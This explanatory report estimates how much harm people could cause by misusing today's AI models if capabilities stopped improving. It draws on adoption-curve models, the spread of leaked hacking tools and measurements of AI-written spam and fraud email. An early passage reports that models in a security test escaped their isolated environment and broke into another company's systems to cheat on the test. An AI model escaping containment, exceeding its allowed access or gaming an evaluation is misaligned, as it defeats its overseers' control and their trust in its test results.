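# How much misuse harm would AI models already in use cause if capabilities stopped improving?

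## What it means to freeze capabilities and forecast the harm

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as defrauding people, breaking into computer networks, or making sexual images of someone without consent. Existing models cause new harm when more people start to misuse them, although much of the worry about misuse concerns models that haven't been released yet. For example, a fraudster who now writes scam messages by hand may start using one of today's chatbots next year. If that improves the messages or lets the fraudster send more of them, people will lose money they would otherwise have kept.

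Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability to more users, more uses and more skilled use. The question here is how much harm diffusion alone would cause if AI models never got better than those already in use. This is a counterfactual, since models are improving fast. The answer is useful in practice for comparison with the harm that new models add, because work on models already in use competes with work on future models for people and money.

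Only harm that somebody intends counts as misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the episode as both dangerous capability and loss of control. A forecast of misuse would exclude it, as it would exclude accidents.

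### Capability, access, adoption and uplift

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's capability from its performance. Performance is a precise measurement, such as the model's error on test data, while capability is a looser notion of which real-world problems the model can solve. CSIS judges whether a capability is dangerous by whether it removes or weakens a real obstacle between an actor and the harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment to a private person does little to remove the obstacles, because that person still has no centrifuges.

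Access is whether a given person can use the capability. It depends on price, on who may open an account, and on safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and account monitoring that stop a model from helping with harm). Access to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is close to permanent because nobody can undo the release. Adoption is whether people with access use the model for the offence in question. For example, a scammer can have a chatbot for years and keep using an old script. The adoption share, written *a*, is the fraction of a given kind of offending that uses AI.

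Uplift, written *u*, is the proportional increase in harm when an offender uses AI instead of the best alternative. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers and the press took notice, but the exercise could not measure uplift because it did not compare the chatbot with Google or any other tool. Later studies that made the comparison gave less clear-cut results. Uplift also depends on the offender. A novice, a trained expert and a state programme already have different parts of what the harm requires, so the same model adds something different to each. Any single value of *u* is therefore an average over the people who commit that kind of offence.

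Attributable harm is the harm that would not have happened without AI. Police may learn from chat logs that an offender used AI, but the attributable harm may still be zero if the same victims would have lost the same money to a hand-written letter.

### Two ways to stop the clock

Under a strict freeze, nobody trains or releases a model better than those already deployed. This applies to open-weight and closed models separately, so the best open-weight model stays as far behind the best closed one as it is today. Stronger models that companies have finished but not released stay unreleased. Under a catch-up freeze, nobody passes today's best deployed model, but other developers, including those who publish their weights, may still match it.

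Pilz and colleagues explain why the difference matters. They express the performance *p* that a developer can reach as a function of the money *i* it spends on training computation, *p* = *f*(*i*). The function rises each year because chips provide more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less of it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As the function rises, developers with smaller budgets can reach a given performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and a given budget buys higher performance, which it calls the performance effect. The largest spenders therefore normally keep their lead and reach new capabilities first, even as old ones spread.

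A catch-up freeze puts a cap *P*, the level of today's best deployed model, on what anyone can reach:

*p* = min(*f*(*i*), *P*)

If a freeze only caps the most capable models, the leading developers stay at the cap while everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues describe the same pattern without a freeze in tasks that have a natural limit. For example, classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress on that task is insignificant. A strict freeze also stops everyone else from catching up. The two assumptions give nearly the same forecast where open-weight models can already do what an offender needs, but their forecasts differ where only closed models can.

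Much still changes under either freeze. The number of users grows, and the price of running a model falls. Programmers write better software around the model, such as tools that let it browse, send messages or retry a failed step. Users learn what to ask, and defenders learn too and may use the same models to do it. CSIS notes that performance varies widely with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise, so an offender can get more uplift from an unchanged model. For example, Goldstein and Sastry cite a result in which putting "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's answers.

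This report counts such a rise as diffusion because a halt in model development would not prevent improvements in the surrounding software, and for open-weight models nothing else could easily prevent them either. Someone who thinks of the model and its surrounding software as one product could disagree, call a big improvement in the software a new capability, and get a smaller figure for diffusion. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model also counts as diffusion, because it changes access without changing capability. Further training that takes a model beyond the level allowed by the freeze counts as new capability, whatever the budget.

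*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, distinguishes between frontier and fixed-capability targets for policy, which closely match the two freezes. A frontier target covers the most capable models at a given date, which take ever larger computing clusters to train. A fixed-capability target covers one level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack the power grid, and the cost of reproducing that level drops quickly once somebody has reached it. According to Toner, it often takes only a couple of years to go from needing a world-class cluster to needing a high-end gaming chip. If the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking in the same way, inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

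Most misuse requires only a fixed level of capability. A fraudster needs a model good enough to write the message, and it makes no difference to the victim whether a better one exists elsewhere. A catch-up freeze lets that level of capability keep getting cheaper and closes the gap between the frontier and what everyone has, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. The frontier still matters in one way, because defenders may be able to use the newest models against attackers who have older ones, an argument Toner says has some force in some cases. A freeze would remove that advantage along with the new dangers, so any estimate of the harm new models add has to subtract the harm they help defenders prevent.

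### The harm formula and its three parts

For one kind of offending over one period, the simplest model of attributable harm *H* is

*H* = *B* × *a* × *u*

where *B* is baseline harm, the harm that the same kind of offending would cause without AI, in dollars or victims or whatever unit suits the case. Once offenders have begun to use AI nobody can observe *B* directly. What the police or the banks record, if they record everything, is the total, *B*(1 + *a* × *u*), and getting from the total back to *B* takes an estimate of the other two quantities.

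The formula has two limitations that will matter. It is linear, so doubling adoption doubles the estimated harm, which stops being accurate once victims, profits or offenders run short. If AI-equipped fraudsters take victims from other fraudsters, for example, *u* measured on individual offenders will overstate the effect on total harm. The formula also can't account for people who would commit no offence without AI, because their baseline is zero and a proportional increase on zero is meaningless. Their harm has to be estimated separately, from the number of new offenders and the harm each one does.

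A more elaborate model shows what *u* can include. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They estimate each factor without AI, as a baseline, and then with it. For the best models of autumn 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of nine scenarios. AI contributed through all four factors, and no single factor dominated. They call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them. Human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, and their estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times those from simulated experts (language models prompted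 to act as experts).

Their model leaves out adoption. It compares a world without AI to one in which every attacker uses AI fully and has got past all safeguards, which amounts to setting *a* to 1. That suits its purpose of linking test scores to risk. As a forecast for any particular year, it would overstate the harm from existing models, perhaps by a lot, and it cannot show how much of that harm is still to come.

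To separate diffusion from new capability, let *a*₀ and *u*₀ stand for adoption and uplift today, and *a*₁ and *u*₁ for their values at a later date, with *B* the same throughout. The rise in attributable harm, *B*(*a*₁*u*₁ − *a*₀*u*₀), is the sum of three parts:

- Diffusion alone: *B*(*a*₁ − *a*₀)*u*₀
- New capability alone: *B**a*₀(*u*₁ − *u*₀)
- Interaction: *B*(*a*₁ − *a*₀)(*u*₁ − *u*₀)

Diffusion alone is the harm new adopters do with today's models. New capability alone is the extra harm existing adopters do with better ones. The interaction is the additional harm new adopters do because they have better models than today's. A freeze prevents the new-capability part and the interaction, while stopping further adoption would prevent the diffusion part and the interaction. Adding up the harm prevented by each policy therefore counts the interaction twice. Saying that some percentage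 of future harm "comes from" new models has no definite meaning unless the writer also says how the interaction was counted.

In these formulas, every change in *u* comes from better models. To allow for improvements in tools and skill as well, let *v* be the uplift that today's models would give at the later date, with more practised users and better software. Diffusion then becomes *B*(*a*₁*v* − *a*₀*u*₀), new capability becomes *B**a*₀(*u*₁ − *v*), and the interaction becomes *B*(*a*₁ − *a*₀)(*u*₁ − *v*). The three terms still add up to the same total, and setting *v* equal to *u*₀ gives the original formulas.

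The split is an accounting method, and it can mislead about causes. Some offenders will start using AI only because a new model is much better than the old ones, but the formula still counts them under adoption. A forecast for a world with frozen capabilities should use the adoption share that existing models would reach on their own, which may well be lower than the share actually observed.

### Adoption curves

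New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the remaining non-users thin out. The logistic curve is the usual description:

*a*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling that adoption approaches, *k* is the growth rate, and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when adoption is at half the ceiling and rising fastest. The curve follows from assuming that adoption, *a*, grows at the rate *k* × *a* × (1 − *a*/*L*). While *a* is small relative to *L*, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As *a* nears *L*, that term approaches zero and growth slows toward zero.

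The Bass model gives a reason for the shape. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven products. It has two sorts of adopter: people who take up the product independently, and people who imitate those who already have it. If *F* is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, then

d*F*/d*t* = (1 − *F*)(*p* + *qF*)

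The first bracket represents the people who have yet to adopt. In the second, *p* is the rate of independent adoption and *qF* is the rate of adoption by imitation, which rises as more people adopt. The adoption share is *L* × *F*. New adoptions peak at time ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) if *q* exceeds *p*; otherwise they decline from the start. If *p* is zero and there are a few initial users, the equation becomes the logistic equation. Among offenders, independent adopters would be those who try a chatbot on a scam on their own initiative, and imitators would be those who try it after hearing from an associate that it works.

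*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several extensions of diffusion models that bear on a freeze. One multiplies the adoption rate by a factor that depends on price changes, so cheaper access speeds up adoption even when the product stays the same. Another lets adopters stop using the product. A third covers successive generations of a product, where each new generation takes users from the last and attracts some people the old one would never have reached. In the third model, a strict freeze means there is only one generation, and its adoption continues to its own ceiling.

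How much further adoption can spread depends on its ceiling, *L*, which is hardest to estimate from early data. When adoption is far below *L*, the bracket (1 − *a*/*L*) in the growth formula is so near 1 that quite different ceilings produce almost the same growth, and a little noise hides the difference. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that if growth stays purely exponential until adoption reaches half its ceiling, which is possible for curves that are not exactly logistic, even perfect data from before that point contain no information about *L*. The paper also simulates an infection in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. Two versions with very different immunity and incubation periods produced identical curves for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Criminals who adopt AI early may be a similarly distinct group, more technical than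 the rest, so their adoption may not predict how AI use spreads among the others.

*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proved a limit on forecasting with the Bass model, even when the forecaster has the right equation and already knows the rates of imitation and independent adoption. With *N* eventual adopters, an unbiased estimate of *N* needs on the order of *N*^(2/3) observed adoptions before its error becomes small. For a million eventual adopters, that is about ten thousand adoptions. When adoption spreads mainly by imitation, early growth is so slow that reaching this number takes two-thirds of the time to the peak of new adoptions. The rate of imitation, by contrast, is easy to estimate early.

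Fitted curves also go wrong in practice, usually by levelling off too soon. Van Den Bulte and Lilien reported in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997) that estimated ceilings were often close to the last adoption figure in the data and rose as new data arrived. Across twelve innovations, the estimated ceiling rose roughly 5% when observed adoption rose 10%. *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias towards low ceilings and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating any ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth slows early. The bias is not universal. In *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026), on home solar panels, the estimates settled only after new installations peaked,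 and the early ones erred in the opposite direction from those in an earlier study.

The share of offenders who use AI cannot exceed 100%, which gives forecasters an upper bound they lack when forecasting sales. The bound is weak, because the true ceiling for some offences may be far lower. Forecasters therefore need outside information, such as how far earlier criminal tools spread. Baek and colleagues point out that good outside information about the eventual number of adopters can get around the limit they describe. Without it, a curve fitted to two or three years of AI use mostly reflects the forecaster's own assumptions about *L*.

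### Three grades of evidence

Evidence about misuse varies widely in strength. Goldstein and Sastry's PPOu framework sorts it into three stages: plausibility (whether a system can serve a given malicious use at all), performance (how well it does so), and observed use (whether people actually use it that way).

Evidence of plausibility comes mostly from red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to get the harmful result once. One success is enough to show that *u* might be above zero. A failure shows less, because a better prompt or an added tool might have succeeded. Goldstein and Sastry call this difficulty the capability elicitation problem. It matters a great deal for a forecast with frozen models, because the forecast has to account for what users will learn to do with the same model over the following years, while a test covers only what testers can do with it now.

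Estimates of *u* come from performance studies, which include benchmarks, controlled experiments and models of an offender's costs. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. This is good evidence that a model can pass for a constituent, but it doesn't show whether anyone wants to run such a campaign, and it would be unethical to find out by giving the system to a real propagandist.

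Observed use is the only stage that bears directly on *a*. AI companies monitor their accounts, journalists and investigators follow criminal forums, and others collect incidents in databases. These observations are needed to check expectations. In the 1980s, American officials feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. However, offenders conceal what they do, and those who get caught may differ from those who don't, so a larger set of cases can be as biased as a small one. Case counts also don't measure what the offenders would have done without AI.

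Goldstein and Sastry add a problem they call projection, which is that use of today's system may be a poor guide to the future because both intentions and capabilities change. A freeze assumes that the models' capabilities stay the same, but it is still uncertain how many people will want to use them for harm and how good at it those people will get.

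## How leaked hacking tools spread before AI

Older hacking tools can provide some of the outside evidence needed to forecast AI adoption. Once somebody leaks a tool or publishes its code, that copy stays nearly the same while the number of people using it rises and falls, which makes it a rough natural example of a strict freeze. Three such tools have well-known histories: EternalBlue, which attacks a flaw in Windows; Mirai, which hijacks household devices; and Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing product that criminals pirated.

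### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built it and kept it secret for years. Microsoft published a patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the exploit online, which gave everyone access to a capability that already existed.

The first large harm came 28 days later, on 12 May, when WannaCry used EternalBlue to reach more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry was a self-spreading program that locked files and demanded a ransom, and it led English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Most victims had had two months to install the patch. NotPetya, which also used the exploit, followed on 27 June. It destroyed data at companies such as the shipping line Maersk, and the White House assessed the total damage at more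 than $10 billion.

Some of that damage would have happened without EternalBlue, because NotPetya also spread by using stolen passwords. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, and both states already had capable hackers. The four-week delay is therefore weak evidence of how fast ordinary criminals start using a leaked tool.

WannaCry's first wave ended within hours, after the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the program checked before spreading. Patching took far longer. A variant of WannaCry stopped production at the chipmaker TSMC in August 2018, and in May 2019 the security firm ESET reported record numbers of attempts to use EternalBlue, although some came from companies testing their own networks. Attempts continued for at least two years, but nothing on the scale of the first eleven weeks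 happened again. EternalBlue doesn't work on a patched machine, and by 2019 the number of vulnerable machines had fallen even as attempts increased.

### Mirai

Mirai takes over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It joins them into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that an operator can order to flood a website with traffic until it fails. Three young Americans wrote it and were already using it for large attacks in September 2016. On 30 September, one of them posted the code on a hacking forum, where anyone could copy it.

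Three weeks later, on 21 October, a flood of traffic hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Greenberg's *The Mirai Confessions* lists the *New York Times*, Twitter, the *Guardian*, CNN and the BBC among the sites that went offline. Someone other than Mirai's creators, who was a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty to taking part in the attack with a variant of Mirai. This is about as clear a case of diffusion as there is, because an outsider used three-week-old code to cause a large harm. In late November another operator, trying to capture routers, cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

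Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in 2017. That ended their own botnets, but other people kept adapting the code to new devices. In October 2024 a botnet running a Mirai variant launched an attack of 5.6 terabits per second, about nine times the size of the largest attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website in September 2016. Attacks using Mirai's code have therefore continued for at least eight years, and the largest came late in that period.

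Mirai is less comparable than EternalBlue to an AI model that has stopped improving, because programmers kept changing Mirai's code. Their changes resemble the better software that people write around an unchanged AI model, which this report counts as diffusion. Meanwhile, manufacturers sold many more devices and home connections became faster. Both the code changes and these outside changes made attacks larger, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

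### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike imitates an intruder so that companies can test their defences. The tool dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Criminals downloaded pirated copies from illegal marketplaces. Fortra kept developing the licensed product, while the pirated copies were mostly older versions.

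The tool took much longer to cause large harm than EternalBlue or Mirai did. By 2016, about four years after its release, a gang that investigators named Cobalt was using it to steal from banks. Its heaviest use came later, in ransomware attacks. In 2021 attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's public health service. According to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*, they took over more than 80% of the IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft also says hackers used pirated copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices within two years. TechTarget reports a narrower count from 2023, which linked ransomware families associated with pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

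Misuse of Cobalt Strike probably started slowly because the tool does only part of the job. WannaCry and Mirai spread by themselves, but Cobalt Strike's users have to get into a network, move through it and find a way to be paid. Ransomware gangs made money by demanding ransoms and hired people to do the rest. Many kinds of AI misuse need similar human work, so they may take closer to four years than four weeks to spread.

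In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing body for healthcare organisations, began a joint campaign against the pirated copies. Microsoft's investigators had previously targeted the control servers of one malware family at a time. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes the new approach as larger and more complex because it involved working with the tool's owner to remove illegal copies of a legitimate product. A court order let the companies seize and block the servers and web addresses that the copies relied on. Police joined the effort in 2024 with Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency and involving forces from six other countries.

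Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that, over almost two years, the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% and the partners seized more than 200 web domains. In Operation Morpheus, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers, who took down 593. The average time between detecting a copy and taking it down fell to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

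Fortra has an interest in good news about its own product, but other data also show a steep fall. Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, had seen Cobalt Strike more often than any other malware for five years in a row, but its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) ranks it fourth for 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), the share of Mandiant's investigations that involved Cobalt Strike fell from over a quarter in 2021 to 2% in 2025. These two figures don't show how much of the fall came before the campaign started in 2023. But Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), which counts malware samples instead of investigated break-ins, still lists the tool among the ten most common malware families and reports that one group of attackers used it after exploiting thirteen different software flaws.

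The 80% fall is also only in the use of one tool, and the harm probably fell by less. Attackers had already begun moving to free alternatives such as Sliver before the campaign, and ransomware still accounted for 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. In the harm formula, the campaign cut Cobalt Strike's adoption share *a*, but the harm it prevented also depends on the uplift *u* over the next best tool, which is small if a free substitute works nearly as well. The same applies to taking one AI model away from offenders while similar ones remain available.

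### Why attackers keep old tools

EternalBlue, Mirai and Cobalt Strike are famous because they did great harm, so they are a poor guide to what the average leaked tool does. Most known vulnerabilities never become popular with attackers. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites research that found mass attacks on only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. Allodi and colleagues argue that attackers ignore so many because a new exploit takes effort, and they won't make that effort while the old one is still profitable.

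The model covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary machines, and leaves out the specialists who pursue a few valuable targets. It starts with *N* machines, of which a fraction *θ* have a flaw that the attacker can exploit. Owners install patches at rate *λ*, so after time *t* the number of machines still open to attack is

*N*(*t*) = *Nθ*e^(−*λt*)

Running an existing exploit costs almost nothing, but adding a new one has a fixed cost *C*. If each compromised machine brings in revenue *r*, the new exploit would open a further fraction Δ*θ* of machines, and the attacker discounts future income at rate *δ*, the best time to switch is

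*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln[*C*/*r* − (*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)) × Δ*θ* × *N*]

The formula applies when the expression in square brackets is at least 1. A higher development cost lengthens the wait, while more revenue per machine or more newly exposed machines shortens it. If the new exploit only works on machines that the old one already reaches, Δ*θ* is zero and the attacker has the least reason to hurry. With discount rates of 1% to 20% from the economics literature, the paper calculates a minimum wait of roughly 100 to 400 days.

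To test this, Allodi and colleagues used records that the security company Symantec had collected by July 2013 from more than a million computers, with up to three years of attacks on each. They paired attacks on similar machines and recorded how many days separated them and whether both targeted the same flaw, which produced over 2.3 million observations. When the gap was shorter than about 800 days, the second attack was more likely to reuse the old flaw. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

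The data could not identify individual attackers, so the 800-day figure does not measure how long any one attacker took to switch. The same pattern could also arise because few people can write reliable exploits, or because attackers struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. Allodi and colleagues think the first explanation is unlikely, since underground markets have several competing sellers. Their fullest regression also explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked, so a lot besides work aversion affects what attackers do.

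The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version, but they used two for Internet Explorer 7. The second exploit's code was essentially a rearranged copy of the first, so adding it took almost no work. If AI makes new exploits that easy to make, the model predicts that attackers will replace their old ones much sooner.

More recent figures show that the fastest attackers have become much faster. Google's estimates, reported by Help Net Security, put the average time from a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw at 63 days in 2018 and minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation now typically starts before a patch exists. But attackers also still use old flaws. Recorded Future found 215 vulnerabilities under active exploitation in the first half of 2026. Half of the reports of exploitation came within 31 days of the flaw's disclosure, but the average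 was 564 days because a minority of the flaws were very old (17 dated from 2020 or earlier). A few attackers can move quickly while most move slowly, and the spread of hacking tools depends mostly on the slower majority.

Work aversion delays the rise in *a*, because a fraudster whose scripts still bring in money has little reason to learn a new tool. But once AI is part of the routine, the same aversion will keep today's models in use long after better ones appear. If offenders took up AI as slowly as the attackers in Symantec's data changed exploits, it would take a little over two years for half of them to switch. The comparison is loose, because opening a chatbot takes far less work than writing an exploit.

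### Six stages of a criminal innovation

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) explains how a whole type of cybercrime grows by treating criminals as entrepreneurs. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) sets out the six stages of this account: preconditions, barriers to entry, paths to a larger scale, bottlenecks, weak or absent defenders, and finally saturation, when competition or a shortage of resources stops further growth. Unlike ordinary founders, criminals can't attract investors. A summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Criminals have to fund new products from current profits, so a free leaked tool is very attractive.

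Mirai fits the stages well. The preconditions were millions of cheap devices with factory-set passwords, and customers willing to pay for attacks on websites. The main barrier was the skill needed to write a program that could find and capture devices by itself, and publishing the code removed most of that barrier. Mirai could scale because it spread automatically and operators could sell attacks as a service. Operators still had to keep control servers running, and when an owner restarted a device, they lost it until they captured it again.

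The defence was weak because the people who could have secured the devices were not the ones harmed. Owners of hijacked cameras usually noticed nothing and manufacturers had already been paid, while the attacks hurt Dyn and the websites that relied on it. Mirai also quickly saturated the supply of vulnerable devices. Its infections peaked at about 600,000 devices in November 2016, and rival operators were taking devices from one another. A new operator could then add another botnet without adding much total attack capacity, and this kind of crowding makes the simple formula *B* × *a* × *u* overstate harm.

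The six stages have no quantities attached, so they are easier to fit to a finished story than to use for forecasting. An analyst in late 2016 who concluded from the competition for devices that Mirai was close to its limit would have been right about the devices then in people's homes but badly wrong about the attacks of 2024. The ceiling *L* in an adoption or harm curve depends on how many targets the rest of the economy supplies, so it can rise even when the tool stays the same.

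Hughes and colleagues argue that cybercriminals rarely invent new technology because they lack the research money, equipment and skills. Instead, they mostly adapt what governments, companies and academics produce. EternalBlue came from an intelligence agency and Cobalt Strike from a legitimate business. Hackers did create Mirai, but its basic method of trying factory-set passwords was old. If the same is true of AI, criminals won't advance capabilities by themselves during a freeze, though they may get very good at using what they already have.

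### Where the comparison with AI fails

EternalBlue exploited one flaw in one operating system, while a language model can write a scam message, translate it and help fix the program that sends it. One adoption curve can't describe all those uses, and blocking one leaves the others available. A model can also help an attacker write a new exploit when an old one stops working, so it may keep older kinds of attack working longer as well as add new ones. Forecasters have begun to model AI-enabled worms for this reason.

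Uplift from chatbots is also likely to rise faster after release than uplift from the older tools did, because users can get better results from an unchanged chatbot by asking better questions. Mirai's variants are the closest parallel, but a programmer had to write each one.

A company that hosts an AI model can watch for misuse and close accounts, and early evidence from criminal forums suggests that such safeguards hinder offenders. The NSA could do neither once EternalBlue was public. Even the campaign against Cobalt Strike, the most successful effort of the three, left the pirated files on criminals' computers. It worked because those copies had to communicate with servers that investigators could find and shut down. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home to write letters needs no such server, so similar takedowns would have far fewer targets.

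The biggest difference between leaked exploits and AI models is that an exploit like EternalBlue can reach fewer machines as patches are installed. The e^(−*λt*) term in the work-averse model represents this decline, and after enough patches the exploit is nearly worthless. But no software update makes a person immune to a persuasive message. Banks can add checks on payments and people can learn to recognise a trick, but a fraudster can use a general-purpose model to help write a different one.

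## AI-written spam and business email fraud

Email fraud offers the best measurement so far of how quickly offenders adopt AI, because security companies keep copies of the messages. Hao, Tran and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda Networks studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025) estimates that by April 2025, AI wrote at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise.

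Spam is unsolicited bulk mail, and not all of it is fraud. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a colleague, typically a superior, and asks an employee to wire money. This fraud is much rarer than spam and does far more harm per message.

### How the detectors work

Nothing in an email reliably shows whether a person or a model wrote it. Hao and colleagues therefore tested three detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote those emails, so the share a detector flags as AI-written is its false-positive rate. The researchers also had several models write emails, to test how well the detectors recognised AI text. They then ran the detectors on emails sent after the release. All three flagged a steadily rising share as AI-written, and the published estimates come from the most precise detector.

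These estimates are lower bounds because a precise detector rarely flags human text but misses some AI text. If *s* is the share of AI emails it catches and *φ* is its false-positive rate, the share of all emails it flags is

*f* = *s* × *a* + *φ* × (1 − *a*)

When *φ* is close to zero, *f* is roughly *s* × *a*, which is smaller than the true share *a*. For example, if 17.5% of emails were AI-written, a detector that catches 80% of them and never flags a human-written one would flag 14% of all emails.

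The check measures *φ* on human writing from 2022, so it may be out of date. If human fraudsters have since started using grammar tools or picked up a chatbot's phrasing, the detector may now wrongly flag more of their emails. The data could also understate AI use, since they contain only emails that Barracuda caught and AI may help messages get past filters. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken.

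More important for a forecast, the study counts messages rather than offenders, so the 51% doesn't mean that half of spammers use AI. One operator who sends a thousand AI-generated versions of an advert raises the AI share as much as a thousand beginners who each send one.

### What the two curves look like

In *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, Elizabeth Greenberg reports that the AI share of spam rose continually from ChatGPT's launch to early 2024, jumped in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July of that year. The AI share of business email compromise spiked at just over 10% in July 2023 and had reached only 14% almost two years later. The jump in spam could have happened because a few bulk senders switched to AI at once, or because a better or cheaper model became available. We can't tell which from the text of the emails.

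Attackers mostly used AI to polish their writing. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human ones, but conveyed about the same urgency. Attackers also seemed to generate reworded copies of one message to test which versions got past filters and drew the most clicks. Asaf Cidon, a co-author of the study, said in Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026) that the team had found no entirely new forms of trickery as of spring 2025.

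Cidon's account of business email compromise suggests why AI spread more slowly there. The criminals often break into the company's network and study its finances, current deals and who reports to whom before writing the email, so a model that improves the wording saves them only a small part of the work. Cobalt Strike probably spread slowly among criminals for a similar reason.

### An illustration of where the curves might lead

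This illustration, which is not a forecast, assumes that AI wrote 1% of each kind of email when ChatGPT launched and that adoption follows the logistic curve towards a ceiling of 100%. On that curve, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is AI's share of the emails, rises by the growth rate *k* every month. It is −4.60 at a share of 1%. For spam it had reached 0.04 by April 2025, 29 months after launch, so *k* is 4.64/29, or about 0.16 a month. For business email compromise it had reached −1.82, so *k* is about 0.096. At that rate, AI's share of business email compromise would pass 50% after 4.60/0.096 months, or about 48, which is November 2026. Its share of spam would by then be about 96%.

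The result for business email compromise depends heavily on the assumptions. The curves in this table all pass through 14% in April 2025:

| Assumptions | AI share in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1% at launch, 100% ceiling | 50% |
| 1% at launch, 50% ceiling | 36% |
| 0.1% at launch, 100% ceiling | 82% |
| 3% at launch, 100% ceiling | 33% |
| 10% in July 2023, 100% ceiling | 19% |

The last row assumes the July 2023 spike was real. The first curve puts the AI share in that month at only 2%, but the detectors found more than 10%. The spike may be noise, but if it isn't, adoption has grown slowly since mid-2023 and AI is still a long time from writing half of business email compromise. The spam curve also fits badly. It rises from 20% in July 2024 to 51% in April 2025, but the observed share mostly fluctuated over that period. The AI share of spam may have been levelling off near half.

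Nobody appears to have rerun these detectors on mail sent after April 2025, so the November 2026 values remain unchecked. The most widely quoted newer figure is 82.6%. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-written phishing (emails that try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening something harmful), takes it from an industry report as the share of phishing emails that showed signs of AI use. Digital Watch's *AI-driven scams dominate malicious email campaigns* attributes the same number to the Catalan Cybersecurity Agency, but as the share of emails with malicious links that include AI-made text, video or voice. This is probably one measurement quoted twice, since two independent ones would be unlikely to match to the decimal. "Signs of AI use" is also a looser test than a detector chosen for precision. The figure is compatible with a high ceiling for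 bulk phishing, but it doesn't show whether business email compromise is nearer 19% or 50%.

### Did better models drive the rise?

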